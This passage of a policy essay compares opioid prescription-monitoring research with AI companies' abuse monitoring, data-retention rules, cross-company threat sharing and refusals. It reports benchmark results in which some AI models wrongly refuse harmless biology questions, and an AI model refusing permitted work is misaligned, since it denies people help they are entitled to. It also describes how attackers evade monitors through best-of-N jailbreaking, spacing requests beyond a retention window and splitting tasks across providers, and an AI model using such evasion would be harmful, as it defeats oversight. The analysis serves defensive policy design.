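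Later mandates had little effect on opioid prescribing after surgery. *Prescription drug monitoring programs and perioperative opioid prescribing and adverse events* (Constantin, Waljee and colleagues, 2025) examined 597,455 operations on Medicare patients aged 65 or older between 2016 and 2019, comparing 21 states that introduced mandates in 2017 or 2018 with ten that had none. The share of patients who filled an opioid prescription on leaving hospital changed by −0.6 percentage points (margin of error −1.8 to 0.6). The number of days supplied, the total dose and the rate of adverse events didn't clearly change either.

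The exception was the five states that required a check for every Schedule II opioid prescription, where the share of prescriptions lasting more than seven days fell by 3 percentage points. This fits the earlier evidence for broad duties to check, but it is one favourable result among many subgroup tests, and the average daily dose in the same states rose slightly.

Constantin and colleagues suggest that surgeons see little risk of doctor shopping among people recovering from an operation. If the surgeons are right, checking the record will seldom change what they prescribe. Surgeons also prescribe opioids routinely, so they may find the extra step less of a burden than a doctor who rarely prescribes them. A mandatory check is most likely to help when the record contains something the gatekeeper would otherwise miss.

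### Monitoring across requests at one AI company

States took decades to build prescription databases, which depend on pharmacies to send reports and doctors to log in. An AI provider already receives every request through its own systems. But it can compare requests only if it keeps them, and some business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider deletes prompts and answers as soon as it has processed them.

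OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default and lets approved customers exclude their content. Anthropic's policy for its most capable models is stricter. From 9 June 2026, it required 30 days' retention even for customers with zero-retention contracts, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The document gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. Checking each request separately would show only a series of failures and perhaps one success, so the attack is recognizable only when the requests are checked together.

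Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

The length of the record limits what a monitor can find. Suppose a monitor raises an alert when it sees ten related requests within 30 days. Someone who sent nine every 30 days could make about 110 in a year without triggering an alert. A real monitor would consider what the requests contain as well as how many there are, but spacing out requests would still help an attacker. PDMPs keep records for longer, and researchers usually look for doctor shopping over a full year.

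Many companies, especially in regulated industries, said they couldn't use models on these terms. Banks, hospitals and law firms have duties of confidentiality, and they have to notify clients and rewrite contracts when they add a company that stores their data.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's answer is a system that searches for patterns in data the customer holds. Anthropic announced it in September 2026 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, after consulting more than 100 companies. A public beta followed in November.

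The customer's prompts and answers go into its own cloud storage, under encryption keys and access rules it controls. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic, but no one at Anthropic reads the content. The systems look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities, signs of a stolen login, and AI agents that exceed their instructions. If they find a worrying pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that the Safety Case contains neither prompts nor responses. The customer's security staff collect it, look up the conversations in their own storage and decide what to do.

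The cloud provider runs the monitoring on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, and the data never leaves its environment. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay for the storage.

This arrangement works well against stolen logins because the customer is the victim and has a strong reason to investigate. The customer also has the contracts and staff rotas needed to tell a scheduled test from an attack. A bank's security team could use these to identify a test in minutes, while an outside reviewer might never be able to.

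Sending warnings to the customer works much less well if the customer is the one misusing its access, as if a PDMP sent its only alert to the pill mill. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe any duty to investigate a Safety Case or report the outcome. This is a concern even when customers are honest, because voluntary PDMPs, which busy people were free to ignore, had no measurable effect. Anthropic could require customers to close each serious case within a fixed time and report the result in general terms, without revealing any content.

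Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that Anthropic announced the system without saying how far back its rolling window would reach. Anthropic may have withheld the length deliberately, since an attacker who knew it could space out requests to avoid detection, but customers can't judge the protection without it. Until the new system was ready, Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without retention, temporarily giving up monitoring that it had described as necessary.

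OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, leaves the provider with more power to act. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI a signal giving the type and severity of the activity. OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to restrict the customer. Its staff can't see the content, so a customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant material.

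OpenAI can therefore act against a dishonest customer, but it may have to rely on an alert that none of its staff can check. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层,在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers the architecture feasible and says verification is the hard part. He also observes that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some data, so "zero retention" means only that the provider doesn't keep it. The customer must then keep the evidence.

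OpenAI can notify a customer in writing that particular models are no longer eligible for zero retention if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it.

### What AI companies tell one another

Monitoring inside one company has the same weakness as a state PDMP, because it misses requests made elsewhere. In the earlier example, someone who sends nine related requests a month to each of four providers could make 432 in a year without triggering an alert. OpenAI reports that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work, and the companies behind the distillation campaigns switched providers when one blocked them.

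The main channel for sharing information between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's testimony to a House subcommittee in June (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists these as weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, including suspected attackers and technical indicators (traces that an attacker leaves, such as a network address or a web domain); and dangerous capabilities.

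The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) says that members have shared information about security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum planned to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the three companies were using the Forum in April to help detect distillation. Anthropic also passes intelligence from its own investigations to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

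None of these descriptions mentions a shared record of users, and no such record seems to exist. A member may learn that a certain network address belongs to an attacker, but it has no database for checking whether a new applicant for trusted access has applied to another company or lost access at one.

| | PDMP with a broad must-access rule | Monitoring inside one AI company | Frontier Model Forum |
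|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Every controlled drug dispensed in the state | Prompts and answers, often for 30 days | Selected weaknesses, threats and capabilities |
| Who contributes | Every pharmacy, by law | The company's own systems | Members, voluntarily |
| Whom it covers | All patients who receive the drugs | All accounts, with exceptions for some businesses | Suspected attackers |
| Check before approval | Required | Automatic for single requests; patterns may emerge later | No published requirement |

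The Forum's channel is more like the warnings pharmacists circulate about new kinds of forgery than like a PDMP. Such warnings are useful, especially against jailbreaks, because a technique that works on one company's model may work on another's. But someone has to become suspicious before a warning goes out, and doctor shoppers and people who split up harmful tasks avoid arousing suspicion.

Competition law is one obstacle to going further. If rival companies agree to refuse a customer, it can look like an illegal boycott. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also argued for strengthening existing channels instead of creating new institutions, and for sharing a few meaningful signals instead of a lot of data. That is sensible for warnings about attackers, but the useful signal of doctor shopping appeared only after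 states collected records of many sales that were unremarkable individually.

### The privacy objection

A log of prompts can reveal far more than a list of prescriptions. A PDMP entry shows that someone received 20 oxycodone tablets on a given date. A conversation with an AI model may contain a medical history, a company's unreleased product or a client's confession to a lawyer. Pooling these logs across companies would create a very attractive target for thieves and governments, and people might stop asking legitimate questions if they knew every provider could see them. PDMPs began as police tools, so investigators would probably want access to an AI version.

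A shared record can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly bans a researcher and every other company sees the ban, the researcher loses the chance of a fairer decision elsewhere (see "What refusals cost legitimate users").

The systems from Anthropic and OpenAI partly answer this objection by showing that a company can search for patterns without letting its employees read the conversations. But customers must still trust that the software looks only for what the company says it looks for. The systems also suit businesses with their own cloud storage and security staff, so individual researchers benefit less.

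A register shared between companies could be limited to trusted access programmes. It would record who holds access, at which tier, since when, and whether a company has withdrawn it. It would not need to include conversations, and ordinary users would not appear in it. A company would check the register before approving an application, much as a doctor checks a PDMP before prescribing.

PDMPs record the drugs that pharmacies supplied but not the requests that doctors refused, so the next doctor can form an independent opinion from the facts. An AI register could likewise leave out rejected applications. Withdrawals of access for proven misuse are harder to leave out, since a second company most needs to know about those. Each withdrawal record could include a short reason, an expiry date and a way for the person to challenge it.

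The companies could avoid exchanging names by replacing each customer's identity document number with a scrambled code. Two companies could then match codes without revealing the rest of their customer lists. But a nine-digit document number has only a billion possible values, so a computer could scramble them all and compare the results with the shared codes to recover the numbers. A neutral body would therefore have to add a secret key before producing the codes, and log every search.

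Such a register would expose one passport used for accounts in two companies' programmes under different names, and it would stop a person banned for misuse at one company from getting access at another. Holding access at three companies would be little evidence of misuse, because a good penetration tester may well want all three. The register would not reveal that someone had split a harmful task between providers. Detecting that would require comparing what people asked, which is the information that most deserves privacy. Companies could reserve such comparisons for accounts that one of them already has specific grounds to suspect, but they would then miss cases in which nobody has any grounds.

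### Which findings should carry over

The best-supported finding is that checks must not depend on someone choosing to run them. When searching a database was voluntary, doctors rarely did it, and the databases had no detectable benefit. An AI company can build the check into its approval process, so that every application for trusted access and every unusually risky series of requests is checked before it goes through.

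An automatic check should have a smaller effect than a must-access rule, because most of the fall in prescribing in Kentucky seems to have come from hassle, which software removes. That leaves the effect of information, and Buchmueller and Carey's figure of 8% fewer patients with five or more prescribers may also include some hassle. But honest users should lose much less than Kentucky's patients did. Hassle could return at smaller firms that build products on someone else's model. If they had to complete a review for each request about cybersecurity, some would probably block the subject altogether, like the low-volume prescribers who gave up opioids.

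The evidence for universal coverage is good but less decisive. Broad duties to check records reduced excessive quantities more than duties triggered by suspicion, and some patients apparently crossed state borders to avoid a check. For one AI company, universal coverage means including customers who have zero-retention contracts or who reach the model through a cloud platform or reseller. Across the industry, it would mean including companies outside the Forum. SpaceX, for example, signed the White House accord in September but was not among the members Meserole listed. Open-weight models can't be covered, because nobody reports their use.

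Fast reporting has the weakest direct support. Buchmueller and Carey found no clear effect on misuse in twenty states that made pharmacies report more often but didn't require doctors to check the records. Faster reporting might still matter where checks are mandatory, because new data can only help if doctors read it. They also cite a 2016 study in which programmes that covered more drugs and updated at least weekly were followed by larger falls in overdose deaths.

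Sharing records quickly probably matters more for AI than for prescriptions. A doctor shopper needs an appointment for every attempt, so a database that is a day old misses one or two visits. On the busiest day of Alibaba's campaign, the average account sent about 860 requests, and a company that compared accounts only overnight would have found the pattern only after they were all sent. If a company reinstates a tester it banned by mistake, other companies should also learn of that as quickly as they learned of the ban.

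## Where refused people go instead

Better records help doctors refuse the right patients, but patients who are addicted to opioids are still addicted after the refusal. Some give up the drug, while others find another doctor, buy tablets from a friend or switch to heroin. The best evidence on this displacement comes from a drug company's change to a tablet.

### The reformulation of OxyContin

OxyContin, which Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996, is a brand of oxycodone that releases its dose over twelve hours. Each tablet therefore contains a lot of the drug, and people could crush one and snort or inject the whole dose at once. On 5 August 2010, Purdue stopped shipping the original tablets without public notice. Four days later it began shipping only a version that turns gummy when crushed. Patients who swallowed the new tablets got the same pain relief at the same price.

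In 2010, the maker of OxyContin made the tablets harder to crush. For people who crushed them, the effect was similar to being refused the drug by a doctor. In national surveys, misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Over the same period, the US death rate from heroin more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

The new tablets reached every state at once, so researchers couldn't compare states that had them with states that didn't. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, reasoned that the change would matter most where many people had misused the old tablets. Between 2004 and 2009, the share of people who reported misusing OxyContin in the past year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. The basic model was

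heroin death rate = the state's usual level + the national change that year + δ × the state's earlier misuse rate

with a separate δ for each year. If earlier misuse has nothing to do with changes in heroin deaths, δ stays close to zero. It did so in every year before the reformulation and then climbed.

By 2013, each extra percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse was associated with a 0.8-point fall in misuse and about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives about 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people for each point by which misuse fell. One percentage point is 1,000 people per 100,000, so this amounts to about three more heroin deaths a year for every 1,000 people who stopped misusing OxyContin.

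Alpert and colleagues estimate that the reformulation of OxyContin caused as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The heroin death rate doubled in those years, and they calculate that it would have risen by only 21% without the reformulation. That figure depends on extrapolating to a state where nobody had misused OxyContin, and no such state exists, so it is less certain than the comparison between real states. The comparison held up under several checks. Misuse of OxyContin predicted a rise in heroin deaths, but misuse of painkillers in general didn't. Leaving out Florida, which was closing its pill mills at the time, made little difference, and heroin prices hadn't fallen faster in the states with more misuse. Total drug deaths didn't fall, although that estimate is imprecise.

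*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) considered each month from the start of 2009 to the end of 2011 as a possible turning point. For each month, it fitted one curve to the data before and another to the data after, then tested how much the two differed. The clearest difference, and so the most likely turning point, came in August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and September 2010 for heroin deaths. If doctors had simply become more cautious, supplies of the seven other opioids in the DEA's data should also have turned down in the third quarter of 2010, but they showed no clear downturn.

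Evans and colleagues also divided the states into four groups, according to whether they had received a lot of oxycodone before the change and whether they already had many heroin deaths, a rough sign that heroin was easy to buy. Heroin deaths rose most where both were high, and in those states growth in combined deaths from heroin and other opioids didn't slow. In states with a lot of oxycodone but little heroin, combined deaths grew more slowly than before. Nationally, the figures are consistent with one additional heroin death for every opioid death prevented. The change to the tablet seems to have saved lives in some states but not others, depending on how easy it was to buy heroin.

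Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed deaths to 2017 and found that the effects of Purdue's new tablet had become worse. In that year, a state whose earlier misuse was one standard deviation higher had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people because of the reformulation. First-time admissions to heroin treatment had also risen more in states with more earlier misuse, so there was little sign that the new tablet was preventing new addictions, which might have made it beneficial in the long run.

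From 2013, deaths involving synthetic opioids, mainly illicit fentanyl, rose faster in those states. Cocaine deaths then rose too, mostly among people who had also taken a synthetic opioid. Powell and Pacula think that people who switched from OxyContin enlarged the illegal market, and that dealers met the new demand with cheap fentanyl, some of which ended up in other drugs. If so, the reformulation harmed cocaine users who may never have used OxyContin.

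Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, put less of the blame on the reformulation and point out that most opioid tablets shipped to West Virginia were generic oxycodone or hydrocodone. They tested which date best explained the state's shift from prescription to illicit overdoses. The third quarter of 2011, when the number of tablets shipped peaked, fitted better than the reformulation a year earlier. But when they measured shipments by strength, the peak came in late 2012 and fitted worse than the reformulation. Their analysis is also limited because it uses each drug type's share of opioid deaths, and the illicit share rises when prescription deaths fall, even if nobody switches. The disagreement is mainly about which cut in supply sent people to heroin and fentanyl. On either account, people switched after tablets became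 harder to get or to misuse.

### Deaths after doctors had to check

An AI model's refusal is more like a doctor turning away a particular person with a suspicious record than like the introduction of a new kind of tablet. *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic* (Balestra, Liebert and colleagues, 2021) studthe introduction of electronic prescription databases, including those that doctors had no duty to check. Doctors responded by prescribing opioids to fewer people, and most of the lost prescriptions had been going to long-term users. Some of these patients found prescribers in other states or bought diverted tablets. The number of people who reported using heroin rose by 9%, and the paper's preferred estimate is that one person started heroin for every six who lost legal access to opioids.

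Deaths from common prescription opioids fell by 7%, deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids rose by about 14%, and total opioid deaths didn't change, according to *Intended and Unintended Health Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2022), a summary of the study by NBER, an American economics institute.

Joshi and colleagues studied 1,340 counties from 2013 to 2020 and linked must-access rules to 15% more opioid deaths overall. The increase was 14% among White people, 23% among Black people and 32% among Hispanic people. Deaths from natural and semisynthetic opioids, the group that includes oxycodone, were roughly flat overall but rose by 11% among Black people and 14% among Hispanic people.

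A switch to heroin can't explain that last rise, because heroin deaths are counted separately. Joshi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which must-access rules reduced opioid dispensing to Black patients more than to White patients, although Black patients nationally had lower rates of misuse. Some patients who lost a prescription may have bought similar tablets illegally, but the death records can't confirm this.

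The rules may not have caused the whole increase. The same model also links 5% more overdose deaths to laws that make it easier to get naloxone, the antidote to an opioid overdose. Naloxone is unlikely to have caused those deaths. More plausibly, states pass such laws when deaths are already rising, and they may adopt must-access rules at such times too.

Other studies disagree with one another. Some found fewer deaths from prescription opioids after must-access rules, some found more deaths from heroin, and at least one found no change in opioid deaths. Buchmueller and Carey's Medicare study found no significant fall in opioid poisonings. Part of the disagreement comes from timing, since a study that ends before fentanyl spread will miss the most dangerous substitute. There is also some evidence against displacement. Grecu, Dave and Saffer found that addiction treatment admissions for cocaine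 and marijuana fell along with those for opioids, though they should have risen if people were switching to those drugs. Pain clinic laws may not have pushed people to illicit opioids either. Mizushima and colleagues found no clear rise in illicit-opioid deaths after these laws, although an earlier study did.

Since April 2020, doctors in Victoria, Australia, have had to check a patient's record before prescribing monitored drugs. The national drug subsidy scheme tightened its opioid rules two months later. *Prescription opioid supply-restricting policies and hospital use by people prescribed opioid medications* (Nielsen, Picco and colleagues, 2025) compared patients on opioids with similar patients who weren't. Opioid-related emergency visits had been rising among the patients on opioids and then began to fall, but the change did not differ statistically from the comparison group's. Emergency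 visits related to other substances jumped by about 11 per 100,000 patients relative to the comparison group. By March 2022, these visits had dropped below their earlier level.

Nielsen and colleagues conclude that some restrictions can reduce opioid harm without a lasting rise in harm from other substances. Most opioid deaths in Australia involve prescription drugs, so Victoria may resemble the American states where heroin was scarce. But the study included only people who had received at least two opioid prescriptions in the previous six months. Anyone whom doctors cut off completely left the group within six months, and the researchers stopped counting their hospital visits. These people were the most likely to have switched to other substances, so the return to normal is weaker evidence than it appears. The pandemic also began just as the rules changed, though the researchers adjusted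 for lockdowns.

### The net effect of a refusal

Let h be the harm that would follow if a person got what they asked for, d the share of refused people who switch to another source, and h′ the harm each of them does or suffers there. The average harm that a refusal prevents is then

h − d × h′

Refusing stops reducing total harm when d, the share of refused people who switch to another source, reaches h/h′, the ratio of the original source's harm to the new one's. If the new source is three times as harmful, this happens when a third of the refused people switch.

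Suppose that 40% of refused people switch to a source three times as harmful. If h, the harm without refusal, is 1, the harm after refusal is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, a 20% increase. If 90% switch to a source half as harmful, the harm is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, a 55% decrease. Refusal does more good in the second case, even though more people switch, because the substitute is less harmful.

The drug studies supply rough values for the formula. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15% of people who use painkillers recreationally die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users, which makes heroin about 3.33 times as deadly. If one in six people who lose access starts using heroin, as Balestra and colleagues estimate, the harm after refusal is 3.33 ÷ 6, or about 0.56, times the harm before it.

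| Case | Share who switch | Harm at the new source, if h = 1 | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few switch, to something worse | 40% | 3 | +20% |
| Most switch, to something weaker | 90% | 0.5 | −55% |
| Opioids, heroin only | 17% | 3.3 | −44% |
| Opioids, heroin and other people's tablets | 17% and 44% | 3.3 and 1 | about 0 |

On these figures, deaths among the people who lost access should have fallen by 44%. But total opioid deaths did not fall, and the last row of the table gives one possible reason. People who can't get a prescription may keep taking the same tablets from friends, dealers or doctors in other states. If 44% of them do so at the same risk as before, the benefit disappears. A small survey that Alpert and colleagues cite fits this explanation. After the reformulation, a third of the OxyContin users surveyed had replaced it with other drugs, usually heroin, and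 only 3% had stopped misusing drugs altogether.

Another possible reason is that the people who switch cause more harm than average. Imagine 90 casual users who would each cause one unit of harm and 10 heavy users who would each cause 20, for a total of 290 units. After a refusal, nine of the casual users and all ten heavy users switch to an equally harmful source. The refusal stops 81% of the people but reduces harm by only 28%, from 290 units to 209, because all the heavy users switched.

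The value of h also depends on which harms are included. *Fighting abuse with prescription tracking* (Dave, Erten and colleagues, 2025) examined police reports from 31 states and found that must-access rules reduced women's reports of partner violence by about 9%. Most of the fall came about four years after a rule began. Incidents in which police suspected the attacker of using heroin rose slightly, as we would expect if some people switched to heroin, but too little to cancel the improvement. A policy that leaves the number of overdose deaths unchanged may therefore still reduce other harms.

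### Open-weight models as the other source

Someone refused by a closed AI model can download an open-weight model for free, although running a large one takes expensive hardware or a rented server. The best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the leading closed models that the public can use. For tasks where that gap matters, AI resembles the second case in the table, where many people can switch but only to something weaker.

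A developer can try to make an open-weight model less useful to attackers before releasing it. The Chinese developer Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from the model's training. The model was released in October 2026, and its weights became public on 4 November.

Moonshot's decision resembles Purdue's reformulation of OxyContin more closely than a refusal does. Both companies changed their product for everyone because they couldn't control what people did with it afterwards. Purdue could leave pain relief intact because misusers crushed the tablets and patients didn't. But attackers and defenders need many of the same hacking skills, so removing those skills from a model affects both groups.

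Some misusers have already switched models after meeting strong safeguards, as Zhipu did when it gave up on Claude Fable. But Zhipu is a company with staff and money, and it moved to other closed models, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how many lone attackers would set up an open-weight model.

A weaker model can be more harmful than the one that refused the user. A provider can monitor a user's requests for patterns, close the account or report what it finds to the authorities, but it loses these options when the user moves to a downloaded model. An open-weight model may also answer everything once someone has removed its refusals. For simple attacks, a mediocre model that always helps could be worse than an excellent one that helps occasionally and whose provider keeps a record. For a moderately harmful request, a provider might therefore prevent more harm by giving a limited answer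 and continuing to monitor the user than by refusing outright.

### When a substitute already exists

One view is that refusing is pointless once people can get the same help elsewhere, because it prevents almost nothing and still wastes honest users' time. Irregular, the security testing firm, accepts part of this argument when it advises against requiring verification for beginners' techniques that are easy to find. The drug evidence also supports it. Alpert and colleagues quote two addiction researchers who wrote that demand for a drug "will be met in some way". They suggest that treating addiction may work better than restricting supply, but AI companies have no equivalent treatment for people who want to do harm, such as breaking into a bank.

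The opposing view is that a substitute which is slower, weaker or harder to use still leaves people safer. Users found ways to defeat the new OxyContin tablets, but the methods took so much effort that most people probably didn't bother. Installing an open-weight model is a similar obstacle for an amateur, though a small one for a professional. Switching to a less reliable model also hinders capable attackers, because a complicated attack can require many steps to succeed in a row. If a model completes each of ten steps 95% of the time, it finishes the whole attack about 60% of the time. At 81% per step, it finishes about 12% of the time. Real attackers can retry failed steps, so the gap would be smaller in practice.

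Delay is especially valuable in cybersecurity because defenders can use the time to repair flaws. Suppose the number of systems with a particular flaw halves every two months, and an attacker has to wait six months for an open-weight model that can exploit it. By then only an eighth of the systems are still vulnerable. Even if 90% of refused attackers wait and then use an equally capable model, total harm falls by 89%, since 0.9 × 0.125 is about 0.11. If nobody repairs anything during those six months, harm falls by only 10%.

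In biology, a dangerous laboratory method will work as well in six months as it does today, and the human body can't be patched the way software can. Delaying someone helps only if governments and companies use the time to develop vaccines or screen more orders for synthetic DNA. But the possible harm is so large that preventing even a tenth of it could justify a refusal.

Both arguments depend on the gap between closed and open models, and providers have some influence over its size. If Zhipu had succeeded in extracting Claude Fable's cybersecurity abilities, it could have trained them into its own model and released the weights for anyone to use. Safeguards against distillation therefore also limit what refused users can find elsewhere. Refusals might have the opposite effect by sending more customers to the developers of unrestricted models, much as people leaving OxyContin enlarged the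 market for heroin.

The gap can also close suddenly for one task while staying wide for others. A provider that tests each major open-weight release on the tasks it refuses would know which of its refusals still withhold help that open models can't give. If an open model does a task equally well, h′ is at least as large as h, and the refusal helps only to the extent that people don't bother to switch.

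## What refusals cost legitimate users

A refusal can also hurt someone who had a good reason to ask. Overdose statistics leave out most of this harm, because a patient who loses a prescription is more likely to live with extra pain or spend weeks looking for another doctor than to die. AI users who are wrongly refused lose time or settle for a worse answer, and usually nobody counts those losses.

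### Patients who lose their prescriptions

*Opioid deprescribing* (Langford and Chiu, 2025) links restrictive opioid policies to worse pain, mental health crises and suicide among some patients. One example is the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's 2016 guideline on chronic pain. It was meant to make doctors more careful, but some insurers, employers and states treated its dose and duration figures as hard limits. Doctors then cut doses abruptly or stopped seeing patients, and suicide and illicit opioid use increased.

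In Australia, one in three people with chronic pain reported difficulty getting their continuing prescriptions after the national subsidy scheme tightened its rules in 2020. Some had to visit the doctor more often, and others paid full price.

Patients who already take opioids can have trouble finding a new doctor. In 2019, Lagisetty and colleagues had researchers pose as such patients and telephone clinics, many of which said they would not prescribe opioids. Clinics can't tell over the telephone whether a caller is lying or in real pain, so a clinic that turns away everyone on opioids to avoid false callers also turns away patients who need treatment. When doctors stop prescribing opioids altogether (see "Shared records of who has asked for what"), more patients have to make these calls.

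Agnoli and colleagues found in 2021 that overdoses and mental health crises were more common after doctors reduced the doses of long-term opioid patients. The reductions may not have caused all of the difference, since a doctor may cut the dose of a patient who is already in trouble. But a person whose body has adapted to an opioid goes into withdrawal if the supply stops suddenly, which would explain some of the harm.

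Strict access controls can even block treatment for addiction. Buprenorphine is an opioid that relieves withdrawal and craving, but because it is a controlled drug, pharmacists have the same reasons to hesitate over it as over oxycodone, and some pharmacies won't supply it. A person they turn away may go back to heroin or fentanyl, which would do more harm than almost any amount of diverted buprenorphine. Langford and Chiu describe a "regulatory cascade", in which each level of the health system passes its worries about oversight down to the next. Fewer clinicians choose to treat people who use opioids, and those who do may demand urine tests and signed agreements that they wouldn't ask of a patient with diabetes.

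### Scores that patients can't see

Many American doctors and pharmacists use NarxCare, a commercial product that works with state PDMPs to summarize a patient's prescription history as scores. It gives three-digit scores for opioids, sedatives and stimulants, and another score for the risk of overdose. Scores tend to rise when a patient uses more prescribers and pharmacies, takes higher doses or has overlapping prescriptions. NarxCare's maker doesn't publish the full formula. Patients complain that they may never learn their score, and that they have no practical way to contest it if a doctor turns them away because of it.

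A high NarxCare score has the same weakness as any fixed definition of doctor shopping. In *Opioid prescription patterns among patients who doctor shop; Implications for providers*, Schneberk, Raffetto and colleagues (2020) use Californian data to show how much a count of prescribers can miss, though they didn't test NarxCare itself. They counted patients as doctor shopping if at least six prescribers had given them opioids within six months, and compared them with patients who had received at least six prescriptions in six months from fewer prescribers.

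| | Six or more prescribers | Fewer prescribers |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 37,333 | 298,493 |
| Averaged over 100 milligrams of morphine equivalent a day in their heaviest 90 days | 33.4% | 18.2% |
| Share of all their opioids from one main prescriber | 56% | 86% |

By the percentages in the second row, about 12,500 patients with six or more prescribers took very high doses, as did about 54,300 with fewer. A flag based on six prescribers would therefore have found fewer than one in five of these patients. Two-thirds of the patients it would have flagged never reached that dose.

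The flag would also have outlasted the behaviour. On average, patients in the first group met the definition for only about a third of the time they received opioids. The rest of the time, their prescriptions looked much like the second group's.

Refusals by emergency doctors would have done little to reduce the doctor-shopping group's opioid supply. Emergency departments, urgent care clinics and similar occasional prescribers had written at least one prescription for 88% of the group, but supplied only 1.7% of its opioids by strength. An emergency doctor who refuses everyone with a bad record will also sometimes refuse a person with a broken leg. Schneberk and colleagues suggest referring doctor-shopping patients to treatment instead of concentrating on cutting them off.

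### The case for tighter prescribing

Defenders of tighter prescribing argue that it also kept some people from ever starting opioids. Studies of patients who lost a prescription don't include those people, so the harm is much easier to see than the benefit.

The medical case for starting fewer patients on opioids is good. Langford and Chiu cite evidence that, for long-term pain not caused by cancer, opioids offer no meaningful lasting improvement over a placebo or other medicines. About 80% of patients have side effects, and a notable share become dependent. A new patient may therefore lose little if a doctor refuses to prescribe them.

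Restrictions don't always push people to something worse. After Australia made codeine harder to get, codeine sales and calls to a poisons centre fell, while prescriptions for other opioids rose slightly or not at all. In the United States, though, prescriptions for other opioids, especially codeine, rose after similar limits on hydrocodone.

It is much less certain how many new cases of dependence the restrictions prevented. Opioid use has fallen in many countries, but deaths have not consistently fallen with it. Powell and Pacula found little sign that reformulating OxyContin prevented new addictions.

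The defence is also weaker for people who already take opioids. Patients can often reduce their dose without more pain when they and their doctor plan it together, and most say they would be willing to stop if the doctor thought it possible. The worst outcomes follow reductions imposed on them. A sensible policy can therefore limit new prescriptions strictly and reduce existing ones gradually, which a single dose limit for everyone can't do.

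### Measuring over-refusal

AI developers can measure wrongful refusals more directly than hospitals can, because they can ask a model the same harmless question as often as they like. *BioTIER* tests for wrongful refusals in biology with 144 harmless questions, alongside 398 that a model should refuse to answer for general users. Both sets are needed because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the 398.

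Specialists with doctorates wrote the questions. Ten of the 24 harmless themes, such as basic facts about viruses or the history of bioweapons, lie close to dangerous subjects. The researchers asked each model each question ten times, without follow-up, and three smaller models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. A full answer counted as an answer even if it came with a warning, and a reply that offered only general information counted as a refusal even if it was polite.

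Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. The exceptions were mainly Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and the other Claude models that often over-refused answered between 86% and 89%. Sonnet 4.6 also refused 96.4% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, more than any other model, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%.

Sonnet 4.6 wrongly refused about 34 of the 144 harmless questions and wrongly answered about 14 of the 398 risky ones. Most of the wrongful refusals were on subjects close to the boundary between harmless and risky, so the refusal rate of about a quarter may not apply to biology questions in general. Claude models were also more likely than other companies' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, which is bad for students and teachers.

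A developer can sometimes get better protection without more wrongful refusals. When the researchers retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, it refused 73.5% of the risky questions, up from 45.5% a few weeks earlier, while its answers to harmless questions barely changed. It still let through far more risky questions than Sonnet 4.6 did, so the result doesn't show that a developer can gain the last few points of protection without more wrongful refusals.

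Models other than Claude also over-refuse. Five models from OpenAI, Moonshot and xAI answered between 95.3% and 97.8% of the harmless questions. These tests ended in July, and newer models have since replaced the top ones.

The benchmark understates the harm to scientists in one respect, because it counts refusals as successes even on the 149 questions that verified scientists should be able to ask. A virologist without verified access who is refused an answer to one of these loses something useful. The benchmark also doesn't measure how much harm each refusal does, which might range from the minute a student spends looking up a textbook fact elsewhere to a week lost by a laboratory.

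### Refusing harmless requests on purpose

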